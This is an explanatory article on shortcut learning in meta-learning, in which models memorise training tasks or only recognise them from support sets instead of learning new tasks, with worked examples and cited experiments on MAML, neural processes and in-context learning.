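# Shortcut learning in meta-learning: when task identity replaces the intended signal

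## What a meta-learner is meant to learn, and what it can learn instead

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many small learning problems so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. It suits settings where each problem has little data, such as a speech recogniser that must adjust to a new voice after a few sentences, or a medical model that must fit a patient with only two hospital visits on record. However, a model can score well on the training problems by storing the solution to each one and identifying which one it has been given. Such a model has learned little that helps with a new problem. This failure, which is hard to notice, is called the memorisation problem in meta-learning. It is one case of shortcut learning, in which a model succeeds in training for a reason its designers did not intend.

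### Tasks, support sets and queries

Ordinary supervised learning fits a single function. Training adjusts a network's weights on many pairs of an input x and an answer y until the network predicts y from x. Meta-learning trains on many tasks, each a learning problem with its own relation between inputs and answers. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write that the set-up "treats entire tasks as training examples".

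Each task supplies two sets of data. The support set, D, holds the few labelled examples from which the model should work out the task. The queries, x*, are further inputs from the same task, whose labels the model must predict after seeing the support set. In few-shot image classification, for instance, the support set might contain one labelled picture of each of five kinds of animal, and the queries would be new pictures of the same five kinds.

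Learning then happens on two levels. On the inner level the model adapts to one task, using that task's support set. On the outer level the training procedure compares the model's answers to the queries with the correct ones and changes the shared weights, over many tasks, so that the inner level works better next time. If θ stands for the shared weights and f for the whole procedure from support set to answer, meta-training looks for the θ that minimises the average over tasks of

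loss( f(D, x*; θ), y* ),

where y* is the correct answer to the query. As Finn and colleagues point out, the error on new examples from a task, which would count as test error in an ordinary problem, serves here as the training error.

In the formula, information about the right answer can come from the support set D, the query x* and the weights θ. Designers want the task-specific information to come from D. But the loss measures only whether the answer is right, so a model that can answer correctly from x* and θ alone achieves an equally low loss.

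After meta-training, the designers evaluate the model on meta-test tasks that they kept out of training. For each task, the model receives a support set and then answers queries. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this evaluation should show how well the trained model boosts learning on the individual task, which is a stricter requirement than scoring well.

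### Three kinds of meta-learner

Meta-learners differ mainly in how the support set acts on the answer. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the method of Finn and colleagues, learns a starting point. For each task it measures the loss of the shared weights on the support set and takes one or a few steps of gradient descent, the standard way of reducing a network's error:

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ, D),

where α sets the size of the step. The adapted weights θ′ then answer the queries. The outer level computes the query loss at θ′ but changes θ, so training searches for weights from which a short step lands in a good place for any of the tasks. The exact outer update needs a gradient through a gradient, and a cheaper first-order version drops that term. The method is still in use: *TMAML* (2026) applies the first-order version to forecasting for time series with little history.

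Conditional neural processes adapt to a task by compressing the support set into a summary, leaving the weights unchanged. In the design introduced in *Conditional Neural Processes* (Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2018), one network h turns each labelled example into a vector, rᵢ = h(xᵢ, yᵢ). The method combines these vectors, usually by averaging, into a single vector r, and a second network g makes the prediction from r and the query x*. One of the paper's experiments illustrates the intended behaviour. It treated an image of a handwritten digit as a task, with pixel positions as inputs and brightness as the answer. When the support set was a single black pixel at the edge, which is compatible with almost any digit, the model relied on what its weights had captured about digits in general and predicted the average of all the digits in the dataset. With more pixels in the support set,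 the prediction moved towards the particular digit.

In-context learning happens when a network with fixed weights adapts to examples in its input. The network is usually a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed it at scale with GPT-3, which continues a prompt containing some worked examples followed by a new case. They describe pretraining on text as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner loop, with the tasks implicit in the text. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, deliberately built the same kind of learner. They made many tasks from one set of digit images by applying a random linear transformation to the pixels and reassigning the labels. After 99 examples of a task it had not trained on,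 their transformer classified the next image correctly 73.7% of the time, against 53.7% for MAML.

Kirsch and colleagues count a function from support set and query to answer as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as the support set grows. A model that receives a support set may not meet this criterion. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its prompt or recognises patterns from its training.

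### Shortcut learning

The general concept comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Its best-known example is a network that seems to classify photographs of cows perfectly well. Most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so a rule that detects grass gets most of them right but fails when a cow stands on a beach.

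Shortcut learning differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but fails on new examples of the same kind. The grass rule works on new photographs from the same source because they also show cows on grass. It fails only when the test data differ systematically from the training data, where a rule based on the animal itself would still work. Geirhos and colleagues add that the training data alone do not determine which rule the designers intended, since both rules fit. Whether a rule counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers wanted.

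Another of their examples is closer to meta-learning. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then make a reasonable guess from the hospital's rate of pneumonia. The token is a shortcut, like the grass. If each hospital is a task, the token reveals task identity, meaning which training task an example comes from.

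### A prescription system with patients as tasks

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical automated system that suggests prescriptions to doctors. Each patient is a task. The support set is the patient's medical history, including responses to earlier prescriptions, and the query is the patient's current symptoms. The designers want the system to use the history to tailor its suggestions to each patient.

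Suppose that half of all patients with a certain set of symptoms respond only to drug A and the other half only to drug B, and that a patient's history always shows which. One system learns to look up the earlier response in the history. Another stores the right drug for every training patient in its weights and identifies the patient from details in the query, such as age and an unusual mix of complaints. Both systems are right every time on the training patients.

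The two systems also agree on a new visit by a known patient. The second system identifies the patient and retrieves the drug, even if it never trained on that visit. They differ on a new patient, for whom the second system's weights hold no entry. The first system still looks up the earlier response and is right. The second can go only by the symptoms, so it is right half the time, although the answer is in the history it has just received. Yin and colleagues make the general point that such a system would reach a baseline level of accuracy on new patients, but do no better than ordinary supervised learning on everyone's pooled records. The second system can also fail on a known patient. If a training patient stopped responding to drug A, the updated history would show it, but the system would still suggest drug A.

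The effect on a new task depends on the kind of meta-learner. If MAML's starting weights already give the right answer to every training query, the gradient steps have almost nothing to correct. MAML still takes those steps for a new patient, and they can in principle use the patient's history, but they begin from a poor starting point. A conditional neural process that never needed its summary vector in training has not been trained to use it. The failure is complete memorisation when the model's answer, given the query, does not depend on the support set at all.

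Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, make the same distinction for models that predict medical records, though their concern is privacy. A model should infer tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because the training data shows that person had the disease.

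Real medical data offer this shortcut if a model can easily tell patients apart, and there is evidence that this can be very easy. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, studied classifiers for Parkinson's disease that had several recordings of each person. They shuffled the diagnoses among people, keeping one diagnosis per person, so a recording could help predict the label only by revealing whose it was. On voice data from 22 people, classifiers trained on the shuffled labels still reached a typical score of 0.95 on other recordings of the same people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier trained on the true diagnoses scored about the same, which suggests that it too was mostly identifying people. The effect shrank with more people in the data.

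A test on hospital records shows the same dependence on the number of patients. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) attached a random label, A or B, to each patient's record and checked whether a model could recover it from the rest of the record. A model deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients recovered their labels perfectly (1.000 on the same scale) but was at chance for other patients (0.500). A model trained on 228,508 patients scored only 0.549 on those patients. Neither study used a meta-learner, so they show only that the conditions for the shortcut exist in medical data and that a small number of patients makes it easier to take.

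Rahmani, Venkitaraman and Frossard (2022) report the problem in a medical meta-learner in *A Meta-GNN approach to personalized seizure detection and classification*. They trained MAML on brain recordings from 97 patients, treating each patient as a task, and tested it on 26 others. They write that memorisation strongly affected test performance, and they changed the training objective to reduce memorisation. Since they give no test score for the unchanged method, the size of the effect is unknown.

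### Score, feature and ability

Three things in the prescription example are easy to confuse. The training score is the average accuracy on the training patients' queries. The feature the model uses is what its answers depend on, here either the earlier response in the history or the patient's identity. The ability the designers want is to prescribe well for people outside the training set, given their histories. The two imagined systems have the same training score but use different features, so they differ in this ability. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and in meta-training the target is the training score.

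A test set does not help if it measures the wrong one of the three. A system that has memorised its training patients passes a test on new visits by those same patients. Such tests are common in medical machine learning. Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review in which 28 of 62 diagnostic papers with repeated measurements had recordings of the same person in both the training and test data.

A good result on new patients does not establish which feature the model learned. *User-Adaptive Meta-Learning for Cold-Start Medication Recommendation with Uncertainty Filtering* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system much like the imagined one. Each patient is a task, the earlier visits are the support set and the last visit is the query. On a public set of intensive-care records, the version without adaptation scored 0.597 on test patients by F1, a measure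 from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing drugs. Adapting to the patient's own earlier visits raised the score to 0.630. Adapting only to similar visits by other patients raised it to 0.615, more than half of that gain, even though the adaptation step used none of the patient's own earlier prescriptions. Some of the apparent learning about the individual may therefore come from further training on similar cases.

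## Ignoring the support set: complete memorisation

A prescription system that recognises its patients from their queries can ignore their histories. In December 2019, Yin and colleagues formally defined this behaviour and showed that it occurs in standard meta-learners. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, call memorisation a "central and well-known risk" and report a related failure when each user is treated as a task. It is less clear how often memorisation occurs, because later experiments with the same kinds of task gave much milder results.

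### The definition

In the terms of Yin and colleagues, a meta-learner shows complete memorisation when it ignores the support set, so that

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0.

Here ŷ* is the model's answer to the query, with a hat to distinguish it from the correct answer y*. D is the support set, x* is the query and θ stands for the shared weights at the end of meta-training. The letter I denotes conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much D reduces the uncertainty about ŷ* for someone who already knows x* and θ. With H for entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, it is

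I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = H(ŷ* | x*, θ) − H(ŷ* | x*, θ, D).

If the difference is zero, the model gives the same answer, or the same probabilities over answers, whichever support set accompanies the query.

The condition on x* is essential because histories and answers are correlated even in the memorising prescription system. Patients whose history shows a response to drug A mostly get drug A, because both the history and the answer depend on who the patient is. Once the query has identified the patient, the history makes no further difference to the answer.

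A mutual information of zero on the training tasks alone is not evidence of memorisation. The other prescription system looks up the earlier response in the history, but any one training patient's history always indicates the same drug. The system's answer to that patient's query therefore never varies, and its mutual information is also zero. In general, if the query identifies the task, every model that is always right on the training tasks satisfies the equation on those tasks, whether or not it reads the support set. The two systems differ only when the same query can come with support sets that call for different answers, as happens with new patients whose symptoms look alike or when an experimenter swaps histories between patients.

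### When ignoring the support set does harm

A model can ignore D and still be right, provided the query settles the answer in new tasks as well as old ones. A network that tells dogs from cats under one permanent labelling needs no labelled examples at test time. Yin and colleagues locate the harm in a gap between two quantities:

I(y*; D | x*) ≫ I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ).

The left side measures how much the correct answer depends on the support set, given the query, and the right side measures the same for the model's answer. If a new patient's symptoms leave drugs A and B equally likely to work, there is one bit of uncertainty about the right drug. The history removes all of it, so the left side is 1. The right side is 1 for the system that reads the history and 0 for the one that memorised its patients.

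Models can also fall between these extremes. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) describes a spectrum along which meta-learners vary in how much weight they give the support set, with complete memorisation at the limit. Mutual information measures only whether the model uses the support set, so a high value does not guarantee good answers. A system that always prescribed the drug that had failed before would also score a full bit, since its answers depend entirely on the history.

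### Mutually exclusive tasks

Whether a model can do well in training without the support set depends on the tasks. Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single fixed function from query to answer can solve them all. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, illustrate this with dogs and cats. One task labels dogs 0 and cats 1, and the other swaps the labels. A fixed function gives each photograph the same answer in both tasks, so it is right in one and wrong in the other, and its accuracy averages 50% no matter how large the network is. A single labelled photograph in the support set is enough to determine which labelling applies.

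If every task uses the first labelling, the conflict disappears. A fixed function can then label every training query correctly without the support set.

The conflict can also disappear without any change to the labels. Suppose every photograph in the second task had a red border. One function could then solve both tasks by reversing its answer whenever it detected the border. Mutual exclusivity therefore depends on the query's contents as well as the labels, and any detail that identifies the task can remove it.

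Few-shot image benchmarks had long been mutually exclusive by convention. For each task, researchers drew a few classes and numbered them at random, so a class might be number 3 in one task and number 5 in the next. Yin and colleagues pointed out that most meta-learning algorithms implicitly depended on this kind of construction. Memorisation probably attracted little attention earlier in part because the standard benchmarks ruled it out. Other kinds of task lack this protection by default. In regression, for example, the answer is a quantity such as an angle, so there are no class numbers to shuffle.

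### Memorising functions rather than examples

A memorising meta-learner stores whole functions rather than the individual examples stored in ordinary overfitting, so the memorising prescription system could still handle a new visit by a known patient.

Yin and colleagues compare a model that ignores the support set to a student who knows every existing type of mathematics problem by heart. The student can do the homework without attending class, but cannot solve a new type of problem.

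This difference affects which remedies should work. Pan and colleagues argue that the usual defences against overfitting, such as dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training) and penalties on large weights, act within a single problem and so do not stop a model from memorising tasks. A function that solves all the training tasks can be smooth and simple and can generalise well within them, so it need not look overfitted.

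A meta-learner can use the support set and still fail on new tasks. Rajendran and colleagues call this learner overfitting. The model uses the labelled examples successfully on the training tasks, but its way of using them does not carry over to new ones. They observed both learner overfitting and memorisation with MAML on Mini-ImageNet, a set of 100 classes of photographs, when they kept the class numbers fixed. Two runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, did badly on new classes. In one, accuracy on the training tasks was already high before the model had adapted to the support set, a sign of memorisation. In the other, adaptation clearly improved accuracy on the training tasks but did not help on new ones. A low score on new tasks can therefore result from either failure.

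The submitted version of their paper described memorisation as overfitting of the inner loop. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected to this in a report published with the paper. The reviewer wrote that overfitting in the inner loop would mean relying too much on the support set, whereas a memorising model relies on it too little, and attributed both failures to the outer loop. This fits the formal definition better, since the outer loop sets θ, and complete memorisation describes what a model with a given θ does.

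### Sine waves that carry their own label

The simplest experiment by Yin and colleagues uses sine waves. Each task is a curve y = A sin(u), with a little noise, and the tasks differ only in the amplitude A, which takes one of 20 values in training. The position u lies between −5 and 5. Given u alone, the tasks are mutually exclusive. At u = 1, for example, the correct answer is about 1.68 if the amplitude is 2.0 but about 0.42 if it is 0.5, so the model has to work out the amplitude from the support set. One labelled point is nearly enough, because dividing y by sin(u) gives A unless sin(u) is close to zero.

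The experimenters then added the amplitude to every input as a one-hot code, a list of 20 numbers in which one is 1 and the rest are 0. With 20 equally likely amplitudes, the code carries log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, which is all the information needed to tell the tasks apart. A single function of u and the code can therefore solve every training task without the support set.

At test time the code no longer matched the wave. Suppose that the true amplitude is 2.0 but the code is one that meant 0.5 in training. A model that has completely memorised the tasks predicts 0.5 sin(u), so it is off by 1.5 sin(u) at each position. Leaving the noise aside, its expected squared error is

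(2.0 − 0.5)² × E[sin²(u)] ≈ 2.25 × 0.53 ≈ 1.19.

The factor 0.53 is the average of sin²(u) for positions spread evenly between −5 and 5, which equals 1/2 − sin(10)/20. The error stays at 1.19 whether the model is given five labelled examples or five hundred, because it does not use them. A model that worked out the amplitude from the support set would have an error close to zero.

Without the code, both MAML and conditional neural processes (CNPs) solved the sine tasks. With the code included, Yin and colleagues found that both learned the memorising solution and did poorly at test. The test is harsh because the code is perfectly reliable in training and then becomes misleading. A model could reasonably give the code some weight, but these models kept following it even when labelled examples plainly contradicted it.

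Rajendran and colleagues built a version with no explicit code. They chose ten short, separate intervals between −5 and 5 and gave each its own sine wave, so the position u alone identified the task. MAML memorised the ten waves here too. The curves were simple enough that it could still partly learn new waves in a few gradient steps, but memorisation made it learn them more slowly and less well.

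### Poses of unfamiliar objects

In a more realistic experiment, Yin and colleagues attached no explicit code to the inputs. They used three-dimensional models of objects from the Pascal3D dataset, 50 for training and 15 for testing, and treated each object as a task. The query is a small greyscale picture of the object, and the answer is its rotation about one axis, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model has to measure the rotation from a reference orientation that is specific to the object and not shown in the query. A single picture of a new object is not enough to determine the answer, because the zero point could be anywhere. The model can determine the answer if the support set contains a few labelled views of the object.

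In training, however, the objects look different from one another, so a network can recognise each of the 50 and store its reference orientation. It then does not need the labelled views.

On the 15 new objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39 and the CNP had 8.48. If the correct answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 has an expected squared error of 100/12, or about 8.3. The CNP therefore did no better than a constant guess would, and MAML did better but still not well.

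The gap between the CNP and MAML matches how the two methods work. Yin and colleagues note in an appendix that the CNP ignores the support set, while MAML, which takes its gradient steps regardless, still uses it. So by the strict definition, the CNP is the clearer case of complete memorisation.

### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

For classification, Yin and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each character. They removed the usual random numbering, so each training character kept the same class number throughout training. In the 20-way one-shot task, the support set holds one labelled drawing of each of 20 characters, and the model must identify which of the 20 a new drawing shows. MAML was right 7.8% of the time on new characters, compared with 5% by chance.

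Other groups that repeated this with MAML also got poor results, but less extreme ones. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (Farid and Majumdar, 2021) reports 23.4% with one labelled drawing per character and 75.1% with five. Pan and colleagues got 22.5% with one drawing in a small replication, but the standard deviation was 16 percentage points, so their figure is only a rough guide.

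Farid and Majumdar attribute the difference from the original result to how they grouped the characters. They divided 1,200 training characters into 20 groups and gave each group one class number, so tasks could combine characters in an enormous number of ways. According to them, the original experiment divided the characters into 60 disjoint sets, which suggests that a much smaller number of tasks kept recurring. In both designs, a network could answer from the query alone by learning each character's class number, but memorisation was more severe in the original.

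Rajendran and colleagues got a different result when they trained MAML on 5-way one-shot Omniglot, also with fixed class numbers. It classified new characters correctly 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.7% with the usual random numbering.

| Experiment | Task format | Chance | MAML on new characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 20-way, one drawing each | 5% | 7.8% |
| Pan and colleagues | 20-way, one drawing each | 5% | 22.5% |
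| Farid and Majumdar | 20-way, one drawing each | 5% | 23.4% |
| Farid and Majumdar | 20-way, five drawings each | 5% | 75.1% |
| Rajendran and colleagues | 5-way, one drawing each | 20% | 98.1% |

All five results come from the same dataset with fixed labels, so fixed labels alone cannot explain the low scores.

### Fixed labels permit memorisation but do not force it

Choosing among five characters is easier than choosing among 20, but early stopping also contributed to the 98.1%. Rajendran and colleagues trained for 60,000 steps, checked the model every 1,000 steps on a separate set of validation characters, and kept the version that did best. In Pan and colleagues' 20-way experiment, MAML's accuracy on validation characters first rose and then fell as the model began to memorise. If the same happened in the 5-way experiment, early stopping would have selected a model near peak accuracy.

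The 98.1% thus shows that training with fixed labels can reach a solution that adapts well to new characters, but not that further training would have stayed there. Early stopping also uses information that is absent from the training loss, since it selects the model by its performance on characters outside the training set. Rajendran and colleagues conclude that a model can avoid memorisation on such tasks if it has enough training data.

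Their pose experiment does not have this complication, because they trained to the end and averaged the test error over the last 1,000 steps. The MAML baseline with an error of 5.39 had used weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Without the penalty, the error fell to 3.74, averaged over five runs. They attributed the higher error to too strong a penalty, which had kept the network from fitting the data properly. Some of the apparent damage from memorisation was therefore due to a badly tuned baseline, but not all of it. When they also added random offsets to the angles, which makes the tasks mutually exclusive, the error fell further, to 2.34.

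Results on Mini-ImageNet also suggest that memorisation may not explain all of a low score. In 5-way one-shot classification, MAML scored 46.0% with the usual random tasks and 30.2% with fixed ones. Rajendran and colleagues ran the same comparison on Prototypical Networks, a method that assigns a query to the class whose labelled examples it most resembles. This method cannot ignore the support set, and renumbering the classes does not affect it. Its accuracy still fell from 37.2% with random tasks to 32.5% with fixed ones, probably because fixed tasks always group the same classes together, so the model trains on fewer distinct comparisons. For MAML, random numbering within the same fixed groups raised accuracy to 42.7%, so the fixed labels account for most of its loss and the lack of variety for the rest.

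Later research on sequence models makes the same distinction under different names, contrasting in-context learning with *in-weight learning*, which means answering from what the weights have stored. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) proposes that a model relies on its weights for kinds of input it has seen often enough to predict well, and on the context for kinds it has seen rarely, when the examples there are useful.

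*On the Importance of Gating* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether a network memorises labels or reads them from the sequence also depends on how it is initialised. The paper studies a simplified state space model, a type of network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running summary of it. The training data contain P items, each with a permanent label of +1 or −1. In each sequence, the model receives some items with their labels and must then give the label of one of them. Each label in the sequence is flipped with small probability ε, and the correct answer is the label as shown. A model that relies on the memorised permanent labels is therefore right with probability 1 − ε, while one that reads the sequence can be right every time.

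The network's gating controls how quickly its summary fades. If α is the share of the relevant example's signal that survives until the query, the contribution from reading starts to grow faster than the contribution from memory by a factor of

Pα² / [(1 − 2ε)(1 + α)²].

With 100 items and 5% of labels flipped, the factor is about 12 when half the signal survives (α = 0.5). It falls to about 0.25 when only a twentieth survives (α = 0.05), so memorisation then starts with a fourfold advantage. The two cases have the same tasks and labels and differ only in the network's initial setting.

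Tong and colleagues find that even with strong gating, the simplified model eventually switches from memorisation to reading the support set, although this can take an extremely long time. In their data, a model that relies on memorisation still gets a fraction ε of the answers wrong. If the labels never changed, it would not make these errors, and switching would do less to reduce the training loss.

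## Using the support set only to recognise a known task

A model can rely heavily on its support set and still be unable to learn a new task. It may have stored the training tasks in its weights and use the labelled examples only to identify which of those tasks it has been given. This is called task recognition, or task identification. Task learning means inferring from the support set a rule that need not have occurred in training.

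The prescription example shows how close recognition is to complete memorisation. The memorising system identifies its patients from the query. A recognising system could use each patient's history only as a lookup key, identifying the patient from details such as the dates of earlier visits and then retrieving the same stored drugs. Neither system has stored drugs for a new patient. But the recognising system's answer changes if someone swaps in another patient's history, so it does not meet the definition of complete memorisation.

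### A coin example

Suppose each task is a coin. The support set is a series of flips, and the query is whether the next flip will land heads. In training, half the coins land heads with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8.

A recogniser has stored these two values and uses the flips to infer which one applies. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four (0.8/0.2), and each tail divides them by four, so after h heads and t tails the odds are 4^(h−t) to 1. A learner has stored nothing about particular coins and estimates the probability of heads with Laplace's rule of succession, (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

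After three heads in four flips, the odds in favour of 0.8 are 16 to 1. The recogniser's prediction for heads is

(16/17) × 0.8 + (1/17) × 0.2 ≈ 0.76,

and the learner's is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. If the coin really has a bias of 0.8, the recogniser is closer.

Take a new coin with a bias of 0.6 that has landed heads 60 times in 100 flips. The recogniser's odds favouring 0.8 over 0.2 are 4²⁰ to 1, more than a trillion to one, so it predicts 0.80. The learner predicts 61/102 ≈ 0.60. More flips would not help the recogniser, because in the long run it predicts 0.8 for every coin that favours heads and 0.2 for every coin that favours tails.

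The size of this error can be measured with log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so a constant forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit per flip. On the 0.6 coin, the recogniser's forecast of 0.8 after 100 flips has an average loss of 1.12 bits, which is worse than the constant forecast, even though that uses no evidence. The learner's average loss is about 0.97 bits, the lowest possible for this coin.

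### What mutual information misses

The coins are mutually exclusive tasks because the query is always the same but the two kinds of coin require different answers. This rules out complete memorisation, but a model can still use the support set only to recognise which kind of coin it has.

The recogniser also doesn't show the gap that Yin and colleagues use to locate harm, in which the correct answer depends on the support set much more than the model's answer does. After many flips of the training coins, the model's forecast is 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the support set. If we treat the model's answer as a random draw from this forecast, the mutual information between the answer and the support set is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, where 0.72 is the entropy of a coin with a bias of 0.8. The mutual information between the correct answer and the support set is also 0.28 bits, so the gap is zero.

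On new coins, the recogniser's answer can even depend on the support set more than the correct answer does. If half of the coins have a bias of 0.4 and half 0.6, the correct answer depends on the support set by only 0.03 bits. The recogniser's answer still depends on it by 0.28 bits, because the recogniser uses the flips only to choose between 0.2 and 0.8, the two answers it already had.

### When recognition is the right behaviour

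On the training coins, no strategy does better on average than recognition, because the recogniser weights the true biases by their probabilities given the observed flips. Averaged over all possible results of four flips, its expected loss on the next flip is 0.795 bits, compared with 0.812 for the learner.

The same holds for richer tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. A network can estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence it is given, or it can identify which stored chain produced the sequence. Gibson and colleagues note that identification needs a shorter sequence to predict well, and that it works on new sequences from a known chain. However, the weights must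 store the transition probabilities of every chain, and a chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities.

Recognition is therefore the right behaviour when the test task is one that appeared in training. The intended system in the prescription example arguably does this. Every patient responds to either drug A or drug B, so the history only has to show which of the two known types a patient belongs to. The same system would be taking a shortcut if its designers also expected it to handle patients who respond to neither drug.

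A forecaster can also combine the two strategies. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that the coin is of neither known kind, in which case every bias is equally likely. After three heads in four flips, it predicts 0.76, like the recogniser. After 60 heads in 100, the odds that the coin is a new kind are about 950 to 1, and it predicts 0.60, like the learner. However, if training includes only the two known kinds, this caution slightly increases the training loss, because the forecaster assigns 10% probability to coins that never appear.

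The mix of training tasks affects this balance. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) shows theoretically that training distributions giving more weight to extreme cases help a model select the right task at test time but harm its generalisation when training data is limited.

### Recognition and learner overfitting

Learner overfitting, in which a model's way of using the support set does not generalise to new tasks, overlaps with task recognition. The coin recogniser is an example of both when given a coin with a bias of 0.6.

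Learner overfitting also includes failures that don't involve task recognition. For example, an image classifier might compare each query with the labelled photographs by colour, because colour happened to separate the classes in training. It has stored no tasks and has a general procedure for using labelled examples, but that procedure fails on new classes that share the same colour.

Recognition, as a way of using the support set, can also occur without the pattern of results called learner overfitting, as when all the test coins have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Rajendran and colleagues call learner overfitting the meta-learning version of ordinary overfitting and point out that it can happen whether or not the tasks are mutually exclusive.

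### From memorisation to learning in one experiment

Kirsch and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different numbers of transformed-digit tasks and observed memorisation, recognition or learning depending on the number. Each network, a transformer, received 100 examples of a task in sequence and predicted each label using the preceding examples, so it had no support set for its first prediction and a support set of 99 for its last.

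The main measurement was the accuracy of the last prediction minus that of the first, which shows how much the model gained from the examples. It was taken on training tasks, on new transformations of the digits, and on transformed pictures of clothing from another dataset, Fashion-MNIST. The model had not trained on any of the test images.

| Behaviour | Gain on training tasks | Gain on new digit tasks | Gain on clothing tasks |
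|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | No | No | No |
| Task identification | Yes | No | No |
| General learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With few training tasks, the model did well on them from the first image, so the examples added nothing. Presumably, each transformation distorts the pixels distinctively enough for the model to identify the task from a single image. With more tasks, the model needed several examples to identify the task, and accuracy rose along the sequence, but only for training tasks. With even more tasks, accuracy also rose along the sequence for new tasks. The switch to general learning required at least 8,192 tasks.

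An increase in accuracy over the sequence is therefore not enough to show that a model can learn new tasks. On the training tasks, a model that only identifies the task also meets Kirsch and colleagues' criterion for a learning algorithm. Comparing accuracy on the training tasks with accuracy on new tasks distinguishes task identification from the ability to learn new tasks.

Model size mattered as well. Ordinary classifiers, which saw one image at a time and had no support set, served as a comparison. The number of tasks they could fit grew in proportion to their size, as expected if they had to store each task. A large enough transformer, trained on enough tasks, could fit a seemingly unlimited number of them and also handled new ones.

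The change was abrupt in individual runs. In separate experiments with a smaller transformer, Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 copies at each number of tasks, varying only the random seed. At around 6,000 tasks, some copies learned a general solution and others memorised. Almost none fell in between, so an average over the copies would have wrongly suggested that most had partly learned the general solution.

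Tests on other datasets support the claim that the general solution is real learning. The transformer was meta-trained only on transformed digits. Given 99 examples of a new task, it reached 62.2% accuracy on clothing and 53.4% on handwritten Japanese characters, where chance is 10%. It also scored 100% on sets of ten random images with random labels. Each image would normally have appeared several times among the 99 examples, so the model could copy its label from them, but it could not have got the label from a stored task. Its learning ability was still limited, as it reached only 19.4% on small colour photographs.

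### Random and flipped labels in early language models

Kirsch and colleagues could test on new tasks because they had made all the training tasks themselves. The text used to train a language model contains an unknown number of tasks, and classifying text by sentiment or topic is almost certainly not new to the model. Experimenters have therefore altered the labels of the examples in the prompt.

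This test has three common versions. With random labels, the examples' labels are assigned at random, and the model should still give the ordinary answer. With flipped labels, every positive review is labelled "negative" and vice versa, and the model should follow the swapped rule. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) stresses that the correct behaviour differs between these two versions. With arbitrary labels, words such as "foo" and "bar" replace the usual labels, so the model can't use the labels' meanings.

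In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, up to the size of GPT-3, prompts containing 16 examples with random labels. Performance was only 0 to 5 percentage points lower than with correct labels, and the average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The examples were still useful, since replacing their text with sentences from an unrelated source lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. The examples evidently showed the models what kind of text and answers to expect, and the link between the two came from training.

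One of the six, MetaICL, was meta-trained on many datasets specifically to improve its in-context learning. Random labels reduced its performance the least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues infer that meta-training had encouraged it to ignore the pairing of inputs and labels. A likely reason is that ordinary label words keep their meaning across datasets, so the tasks were not mutually exclusive and the model rarely needed the pairing.

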